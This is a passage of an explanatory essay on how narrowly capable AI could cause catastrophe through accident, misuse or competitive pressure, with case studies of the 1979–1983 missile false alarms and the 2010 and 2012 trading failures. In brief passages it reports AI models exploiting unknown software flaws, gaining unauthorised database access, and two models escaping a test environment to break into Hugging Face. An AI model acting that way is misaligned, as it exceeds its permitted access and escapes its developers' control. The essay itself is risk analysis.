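# How a narrowly capable AI could cause a catastrophe through accident, misuse or competitive pressure

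## What a narrowly capable AI is and three ways it could cause a catastrophe

A narrowly capable AI is powerful at some tasks but cannot plan and act across all domains as well as people do. Examples include software that designs drug molecules, trades shares or identifies incoming missiles on radar. Such systems can do enormous damage, though much of the public argument about AI disasters concerns a superintelligence that outthinks humanity at everything and pursues its own goals. A narrow system can fail in a way nobody intended (an accident), someone can use it to do harm on purpose (misuse), or rivalry between firms or states can push people into running it before it is ready (competitive pressure).

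In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger made an early case for taking narrow AI seriously. They wrote that a narrow AI may be superhuman within one domain, and that if people can come to harm in that domain, the system is dangerous even if it can do little else. They also doubted that methods for controlling a superintelligence would help much with narrow AI, because a narrow system depends mainly on the humans around it.

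### Why narrowness does not cap the harm

How much harm a system can do depends on what it is good at, what it can act on, how fast it acts and how many copies of it are running. For example, a program might set the disinfectant dose at a city waterworks better than any engineer but be unable to do anything else. If the city installed a new sensor that reports in different units, the program could calculate that dirty water is clean.

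If the program only prints a recommended dose, an engineer who knows that the river is in flood will probably ignore it, but if the program controls the pumps, the dose falls. If each change takes effect the next morning, the laboratory's overnight sample may still catch the mistake. If it takes effect in seconds, untreated water is in the mains before anyone has taken a sample. If 300 cities run the same program and install the same sensor in the same month, the result is a national epidemic, even though the program is no more capable than it was at the start.

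Skill matters here mostly because people give control of important systems, such as a city's pumps, only to programs that do the job well. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly argued that a computer virus with some narrow AI in it would normally have to spread across hardware all over the world to threaten civilisation, but would need only a few machines if it got into the controls of nuclear weapons. A skilled system can also fail suddenly. Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents* that even the most advanced machine-learning tools are fragile in places, and that an unpredictable failure can cripple the power plant, market or weapons platform they are part of.

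AI agents are harder to describe as "narrow". They are models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer, code or a network, and one model may write software, prove theorems and draft contracts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Turchin and Denkenberger would probably not have put such a system in the same category as a chess program. It still counts as limited for this subject, partly because its abilities are uneven and it relies on people for machines, money and access, but mainly because it needs only one of its strengths to cause harm. For example, an agent skilled at finding software flaws can break into a hospital's network whether or not it could run the hospital.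 If agents come to match people in every domain, these mechanisms will still apply, and there will be others.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of systems a society depends on. Published thresholds vary widely, some higher than this and some lower. Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set the threshold at about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

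California's frontier AI law of 2025, known as SB 53, sets a far lower bar. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model would play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The threshold of 50 came out of bargaining, and a committee analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill had 100.

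Under the statute, harm also counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The statute covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a trading program, a molecule generator and a missile-warning computer fall outside it, whatever damage they do. It also excludes any lawful activity of the federal government, which includes much of what the US military might do with AI. The legislature was deliberately targeting the largest models, but this leaves much of the danger from narrow systems to other laws.

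A casualty threshold also excludes near misses. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the incident triggered none of the state's disclosure rules. This is consistent with the statute, which makes loss of control over a model reportable in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, but these are not yet law.

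Whether a narrow AI could cause a catastrophe depends largely on how much harm counts as one. If the threshold is 50 casualties, a single airliner crash qualifies, and narrow software can clearly contribute to a crash. The case that narrow AI could cause extinction is much weaker. Even Turchin and Denkenberger concluded that a narrow AI virus confined to a single domain would not be enough, and that it would take many such viruses at once or one that could affect nearly all computers. For mass death short of extinction, the answer depends on the details of each system.

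### Accident, misuse and competitive pressure

By the late 2010s, analysts commonly sorted AI risks into misuse, in which people use a system unethically and in the clearest cases maliciously, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added a structural perspective, which considers how technology changes people's surroundings and incentives, and how these in turn shape the way people use it. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their main example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.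 On a prominent though disputed reading, this helped cause the First World War even though the trains worked as designed.

Structure in this sense includes monopolies and lost jobs as well as arms races. Competitive pressure is the part most relevant to sudden disasters. It is the incentive to deploy sooner, test less or delegate more because a rival may do so first.

It is not a third kind of event beside accident and misuse. If the waterworks program makes a city ill, that is an accident, whether or not the vendor skipped a month of testing to beat another vendor to the contract. The skipped month made the accident likelier. A crude formula shows how:

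expected disasters = N × p × q

The expected number of disasters is Npq, where N is the number of systems in use, p is the chance that any one of them goes badly wrong, and q is the chance that nobody stops the failure in time. Competition can raise N by speeding up deployment, p by reducing testing, and q by removing human checks. If it doubles all three, the expected number of disasters rises eightfold, even without any new kind of failure. The same formula works for misuse if N is the number of people with access and p is the chance that any one of them attempts an attack.

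Grey and Segerie reason in much this way. They list race dynamics as an amplifier of every risk and give it no category of its own, though they oddly list accidents as an amplifier too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) does make the AI race a category, alongside malicious use, organisational risks and "rogue AIs", meaning agents far more intelligent than people that escape control. But it also describes the race as amplifying the other risks, so the disagreement is mostly about classification. In its example, the race leads a company to save money on information security, the company's model leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it.

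Turchin and Denkenberger sort risks by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is at fault. Their two categories for narrow AI, existing systems and "robotic brains" such as military drones, match the other schemes fairly well.

| Pathway | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Turchin and Denkenberger, examples for narrow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Accident | Organisational risks | Human error: accident in critical infrastructure; wrong command to a robotic army |
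| Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Human terror: AI in dangerous biotechnology; swarms of killer drones |
| Competitive pressure | Structure | AI race | Humans "rationally" taking risks: early adoption of untested AI |

In both rows, the columns for an AI with badly aligned goals of its own are empty, which fits the idea that narrow systems cause harm through people's decisions.

Some cases are hard to classify. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a state that fears a rival's AI can now track its submarines and mobile missiles, and so strikes first while it still can. The AI has worked properly and nobody has obviously misused it, so only the structural perspective of the three explains the war. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter notes that a disaster can result from negligence without anyone intending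 it, so it seems to fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes but still call them accidents. That seems right. If an accident is harm that neither the developer nor the operator intended, it can result from recklessness, and somebody may be to blame for it.

Competition does not always make products more dangerous. Car makers advertise safety because buyers will pay to protect themselves. But this incentive fails when the people harmed are neither buyers nor sellers, as would be true of most victims of a catastrophe. Disasters also happen without much competition. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1986 disasters at the Chernobyl reactor and aboard the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. The anthrax leak is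 a poor example, since an arms race is a large part of why armies had such laboratories, but the other two show that accidents would still happen without competition.

### How a small fault becomes a large one

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of this in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. In a complex system, as he defines it, parts interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that no one has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can take a week to deal with a lost form. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to foresee most of what can go wrong. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine into a serious accident.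 He called these accidents normal because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example. A paper maintenance tag, which no safety analyst would have listed as a hazard, hung over the lights that showed the position of valves in the emergency feedwater lines. As a result, the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed.

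The usual protection is to add safeguards, but this works well only if they fail independently. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If a fifth of each one's failures come from a shared fault, both fail together at least once in 500 times, which is at least 20 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the waterworks, a second program that checks the first one's doses can't catch errors caused by a faulty sensor if it reads the same sensor. Copies of an AI model share its flaws, so an operator who uses one copy to review the others' work can easily create the same problem.

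A human check can fail for the same reason. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it grows when the machine performs well. An engineer who has watched the program choose correct doses for three years comes to see checking as a waste of time. If that engineer also judges the water by looking at the program's display, one bad sensor misleads both the program and the engineer.

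Perrow's pessimism has critics. Some organisations have run aircraft carriers, air traffic control and reactors for long periods without a catastrophe, and researchers who study them credit habits such as reporting every near miss. This is good evidence that catastrophes are not inevitable, but it applies less well to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that engineers understand the inside of a reactor far better than anyone understands the inside of a large neural network. They advise spending less effort on preventing every accident and more on stopping accidents from cascading.

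### Whether the risk is really human

A sceptic might accept all this but object that a tool only does what people let it do. Someone connected the program to the pumps, someone bought the same software for 300 cities, and a better decision by either of them would have prevented the harm. On this view, the danger comes from poor human judgement, and people who talk about AI risk are blaming the wrong thing.

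The premise is correct and shows where to intervene, but the conclusion leaves out the effects of delegation. The city's managers approved the controller but not the dose that made people ill, and they could not have reviewed each dose without losing the speed they had bought the controller for. With decision-support software, which ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides, the person may keep the authority but lose the time or the habit of using it. The AI's ability is part of the cause, because people delegate more to systems that perform better.

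They may also hand over more than they would like. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the US would turn to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval, only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. In this scenario, every official understands the danger but can still conclude that keeping a person in the loop is riskier. Turchin and Denkenberger credit quick human intervention, such as Stanislav Petrov's during the false Soviet missile alarm of 1983, with preventing nuclear war so far. Petrov could intervene because Soviet procedure put an officer between the warning computer and the leadership.

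## The false missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet missile-warning computers both reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Their only job was to sort satellite and radar readings into missile launches and everything else, and to pass the result to people who could start a nuclear war. They followed fixed rules and would not count as AI today, but armed forces now want AI for much the same job.

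### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Soviet radars could detect American warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left leaders at most about 15 minutes to decide what to do. The Oko satellites, new to the warning system in 1983, were meant to extend this to about half an hour by detecting the infrared glow of a rising missile's exhaust. Nine of them, in long elliptical orbits, monitored the American missile fields in turn.

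Infrared sensors also pick up sunlight reflected off the Earth. To reduce this, the designers had each satellite view the missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc, so that reflected sunlight had to pass through a long stretch of atmosphere that absorbed much of it. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how this design probably failed. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and in line with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the sun could strike them at an angle that made them act as mirrors. If the clouds over Malmstrom were high, there was also little air above them to absorb the light. The sensor then received a bright infrared signal much like a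 missile's.

Nobody has confirmed that the clouds were there, but this reconstruction fits what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup, so that it could always see the missile fields from two very different angles.

The computer reported one launch, then a second, and eventually five, as different clouds caught the light. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate these warnings. Tensions were high because new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe and Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise might be cover for an invasion. But Petrov understood that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, not with five missiles, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. In some interviews he said the operators watching the satellite's picture had seen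 no launch and that this helped him decide, but in others he said the rules forbade him to use their information.

### Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war

Petrov later became known as the man who saved the world, although he had no power to launch anything. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile account from a Moscow think tank, describes how the duty officer would report an alarm to the main missile-warning centre, which compared it with data from other sensors. Only a confirmed attack was reported to the supreme commander and the minister of defence. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, told the article's author that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of this chain. Forden and colleagues, however, write that the Soviet Union had brought them into its strategic command system that year. They also think the warnings may have gone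 to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled calls from there asking for more information. If so, the General Staff already had the alarm without Petrov's report, and he contributed his judgement of it.

The ground radars were a stronger check. A missile from Montana needs about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, so real warheads would have appeared on radar around halfway through the flight. Empty radar screens would have been good evidence that the satellite was wrong.

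Soviet leaders also probably would not have fired before anything landed. The Soviet Union had mainly prepared to absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards, rather than to fire while the attacking missiles were still in flight, a policy called launch on warning. On this view, the worst likely result of a confirmed alarm was a preliminary order to ready the forces. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had a couple of minutes to decide and their officers told them an attack was under way.

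A mistake by Petrov could have started a war only if the main centre had accepted it, the radars had failed or given misleading readings, and the leadership had launched before the first explosion. All three were unlikely to happen together. Petrov still made a good call, since he couldn't know whether the later checks would work, but the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is probably false.

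### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American system had a similar double check. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a launch, and radars then tracked the missile itself. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters inside a Colorado mountain, combined the data and sent its analysis to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

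Officers judged an alarm in up to three conference calls, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater. In the first, a missile display conference, they looked at the initial signs. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The last, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but by 1980 nobody had ever called one.

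On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the false attack appeared on its live warning display and on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, links this alarm to a story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. According to Gates, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches.

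NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false. They had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received one for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

A failing 46-cent chip at NORAD caused the next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.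 The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screens showed an attack as well.

Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault. This reproduced the false attack, and bomber crews started their engines again.

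Petrov's reasoning would not have worked in 1979. He dismissed a warning of five missiles because he expected a real war to begin with a mass attack, which is what the test software showed in 1979. That alarm was exposed as false because the other sensors showed no launch. In 1980, Strategic Air Command could also check NORAD's warning against other data, because some of the satellite and radar data reached it directly, without passing through NORAD's faulty equipment. But its duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. The command told him only afterwards to compare the two feeds first under most conditions.

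Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the data and only people could order a response. But GAO wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same faults could have been much more dangerous during a confrontation with Moscow, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. Such a coincidence was plausible, because a Soviet submarine exercise on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, had included a missile launch. The missile's early path seemed to point towards the United States, and NORAD called a threat assessment conference. If both events had happened on the same night, the sensors would have shown real launches while the screens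 showed a false attack.

The alert actions were also risky, because Soviet intelligence might have noticed bombers preparing to take off. When reporters asked whether this could start a chain reaction of alerts, an American defense official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### How much to believe an alarm

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a good sensor will produce mostly false alarms. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

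chance that an alarm is real = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the chance of an attack on a given day, d is the chance that the sensor detects it, and f is the daily chance of a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 in 100,000, d is 99% and f is 1 in 300. Over 30 million days, the sensor would detect 297 of 300 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so about 0.3% of alarms would be real.

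Nobody knows the true value of a. The value of f roughly matches the number of threat assessment conferences NORAD held, which was either zero or two in each year from 1977 to 1983. Lesser alarms were far more common. In 1979 NORAD held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America, or one every five days.

A second sensor, equally good and fully independent, would let operators act only when both report an attack. Both sensors would catch 294 of the 300 attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same day only about 333 times. A double alarm would be far more reliable than a single one, but it would still be real only about 47% of the time.

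The gain depends almost entirely on independence, and even a few common-cause failures destroy most of it:

| Share of each sensor's false alarms that also hit the other | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 20% | 1.4% |
| All | 0.3% |

A second sensor adds nothing if it gives a false alarm every time the first one does. The test software of 1979 could have caused this kind of shared false alarm, because it entered the system where NORAD combined its evidence. Anyone who saw only NORAD's display could have thought that the whole network had detected an attack.

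A crisis also makes leaders more likely to believe a false alarm. If they think the chance of an attack today is 1 in 100, they would judge a single alarm from the same sensor 75% likely to be real, even though the sensor gives just as many false alarms as before. According to Blair, NORAD's procedures had a similar weakness. They treated satellites, radars and strategic intelligence as three equal sources, any two of which could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a bad enough crisis, intelligence would already have pointed to war, so one faulty sensor could have been enough to justify that confidence.

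### An estimate of the yearly risk

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often such an alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the main branch, a false alarm prompts a threat assessment conference, officers escalate it to a missile attack conference, and leaders decide to launch. In another, which applies only in a crisis, officers fail to explain a less serious alarm before the time to decide runs out. A third starts with a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a strike by the other country, and it adds much less to the estimated risk than ordinary false alarms.

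The model multiplies the yearly rate of each kind of alarm by the chance of every later step, adds up the branches to get a total rate x, and converts it into a yearly probability, 1 − e⁻ˣ. The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983. The most likely value for the rate of crises is one in 50 years, which is the rate if only the Cuban Missile Crisis is counted.

In the June 2013 version of the paper, the average estimate of the annual chance of inadvertent nuclear war is 2%, the median is 0.9%, and the 90% range is 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

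The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one warning that had led a US or Russian leader to consider immediate retaliation. It followed the launch of a Norwegian scientific rocket in 1995, and Russia did not fire. For events that have never happened, their method first treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the available cases. With one case and no launch, this gives an average chance of one in three that the next such alarm would end in war. That figure mostly reflects the lack of data and probably raises the estimate.

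The model also uses alarm rates that were already 30 years old and assumes that Russian systems behave like American ones. It treats false alarms and crises as unrelated, though forces on alert may well generate more ambiguous signals. Barrett and colleagues warn that it leaves out many ways for things to go wrong, which would make the estimate too low. The historical record can't settle how high the risk is, because even a 2% yearly risk would leave a nearly even chance of avoiding war for the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes likelihood estimates in this field as largely intuitive and ranging from zero to certainty.

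The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to examine an alarm, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. The exact figures are unreliable, but a reduction is plausible because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 lasted only minutes, and alarms that short are dangerous mainly when a government has even less time to decide.

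### AI in missile warning in 2026

In October, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the United States had retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, the infrared network that correctly showed no attack in June 1980. A new warning network will replace them.

AI is reaching missile warning, although the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were a lower priority for the Pentagon's use of AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Space Force's plans include tools to help missile-warning operators identify the objects they are tracking. In September the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, requested software that would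 merge satellite, radar, video and intelligence data into one picture of space and missile threats (*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, 2026). It wants results within five seconds, and preferably two, with alerts that can go to a human analyst or straight into automated systems. The request doesn't mention nuclear warning, though the same software could be used for it. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) linked the request to the missile and drone attacks of conventional wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran.

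AI could make missile warnings more reliable. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspicious infrared signal with those of known missiles, or detect odd sensor behavior, which might have helped in 1983. In the illustrative example, cutting each sensor's false alarms by 90% would raise the chance that a double alarm is real from 47% to 99%, as long as the sensors stayed independent.

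Merging the data puts that independence at risk. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar feeds, a single error can make both appear to show an attack that isn't happening. Officers could still catch the error if they saw the raw data separately, as Strategic Air Command did in 1980, but they would have little reason to look when a summary arrives in two seconds. They would also get less practice, because a filter would remove nearly all of the possible threats that crews in 1980 had to judge several times a week. When a rare convincing one got through, they would have less experience to draw on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that human control over launch is not a sufficient safeguard if the people in control depend on AI to tell them what is happening.

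A learned classifier also needs examples to learn from. Recordings of harmless events are plentiful. NORAD held 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, each prompted by something its sensors had picked up or by a change to the sensors. There are also many recordings of real missiles, from tests, space launches and conventional wars, so a classifier can learn to recognise a missile. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one, and a program that always answered "no attack" would have made no errors so far.

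Engineers can train on simulated attacks instead, but these reflect their designers' guesses about how an enemy would begin. The false attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 came from such a simulation, and a classifier trained on similar ones would probably have rated it a clear example of an attack.

Testing is also hard. With the illustrative numbers, an alarm from a single system is more likely to be real than false only if the system gives a false alarm less than about once every 100,000 days. Showing this with 95% confidence from live operation alone would take about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm. Replaying old recordings would speed this up, but new satellites produce somewhat different data, and the Oko satellites failed under a combination of sun, cloud and orbit that their designers had not foreseen.

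The shortage of data is worse for systems that try to predict a launch before it happens. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is increasingly building AI into these "left of launch" systems, which could also help it choose what to disable to stop a first strike. A false alarm from such a system could lead to an attack on another country's nuclear forces before any missile had launched, when operators could not use infrared satellites or radar to check the alarm.

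## Automated trading failures in 2010 and 2012

Trading programs act on their own results, whereas the missile-warning computers could only raise an alarm, which people then had minutes to judge. In two accidents on American markets, the "flash crash" of 2010 and a fault at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, programs did most of the damage before the people watching them understood what was wrong. These programs followed simple rules and were far less capable than today's AI.

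### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A Knight program called SMARS, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight rewrote part of SMARS to join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to open on 1 August 2012.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled. The new code of 2012 was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once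 switched Power Peg on.

From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the router's servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending out orders that it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

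Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to the router or displayed on the monitoring screen.

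Staff then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers. Reverting a bad update is often sensible, but the previous version contained Power Peg, so more orders activated it.

A rule already required brokers such as Knight to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's compliance review had found that it met the rule, but the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. NORAD had made much the same mistake in 1979. Knight fixed the system concerned but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

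### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, bad economic news from Europe unsettled markets all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

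The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. Within the previous 12 months, the company had made a sale at least as large using a mix of manual trading and programs that factored in price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

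High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly and try not to hold much at any moment, bought many of the first contracts. At about 2:41 they began to sell them. There were few long-term buyers, so they sold largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This reselling raised the trading volume, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster.

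A simplified model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose fast traders resell each of the program's contracts k times before a long-term buyer takes it, and B is the volume per minute from all unrelated trading. The total volume per minute then settles at

V = B ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

and the program sells 9% of V. If long-term buyers take the contracts immediately, the program's sales settle at about 10% of B. With five resales they settle at about 20%, and with nine at 90%. With eleven or more they never settle, and the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts or something stops it.

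At 2:45:28 the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told the Senate that this triggered an automatic five-second pause. According to IFM (2011), a futures-industry institute, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not trade. Five seconds was long enough for buyers to return. The market reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and prices might have recovered without the pause, but the timing makes its account plausible.

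The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but when many of them stopped at once, most of the buyers disappeared. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids, as low as a penny, that firms had not expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. By 3 p.m. most prices had recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

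### What caused the flash crash

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that it had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said that its contracts were only about 1% of the day's volume and that the price had risen during its sale. Neither point is very convincing. Much of the day's volume came from traders who resold almost immediately, so it is a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. According to the joint report, between 2:32 and 2:45 long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and Waddell & Reed's program alone sold about 35,000. It sold the rest after the low, while prices were recovering. But that recovery shows that the sale could not have caused the crash without a shortage of buyers.

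Economists disagreed mainly about the role of high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that these traders followed the same trading pattern on 6 May as on the days before, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. The researchers had unusually detailed records of individual trades, but most of the team worked at the CFTC, one of the two regulators behind the joint report, so their study is not a fully independent check on that report.

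David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara put more weight on the hours before the sale. They argued that trading had become so one-sided that the firms that normally stand ready to buy were losing money and withdrew. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later disputed their main evidence, finding that the measure of one-sided trading peaked after the crash, not before it.

There was also some misuse. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with trying to lower the E-mini price, including on 6 May 2010, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the next year, but it is unclear how much he contributed to the crash. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) was probably right to say in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

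If, as Kirilenko and colleagues found, the fast traders behaved as they did on any other day, their ordinary behaviour was enough to help turn a large sale into a crash once buyers were scarce.

### Faulty programs and bad interactions

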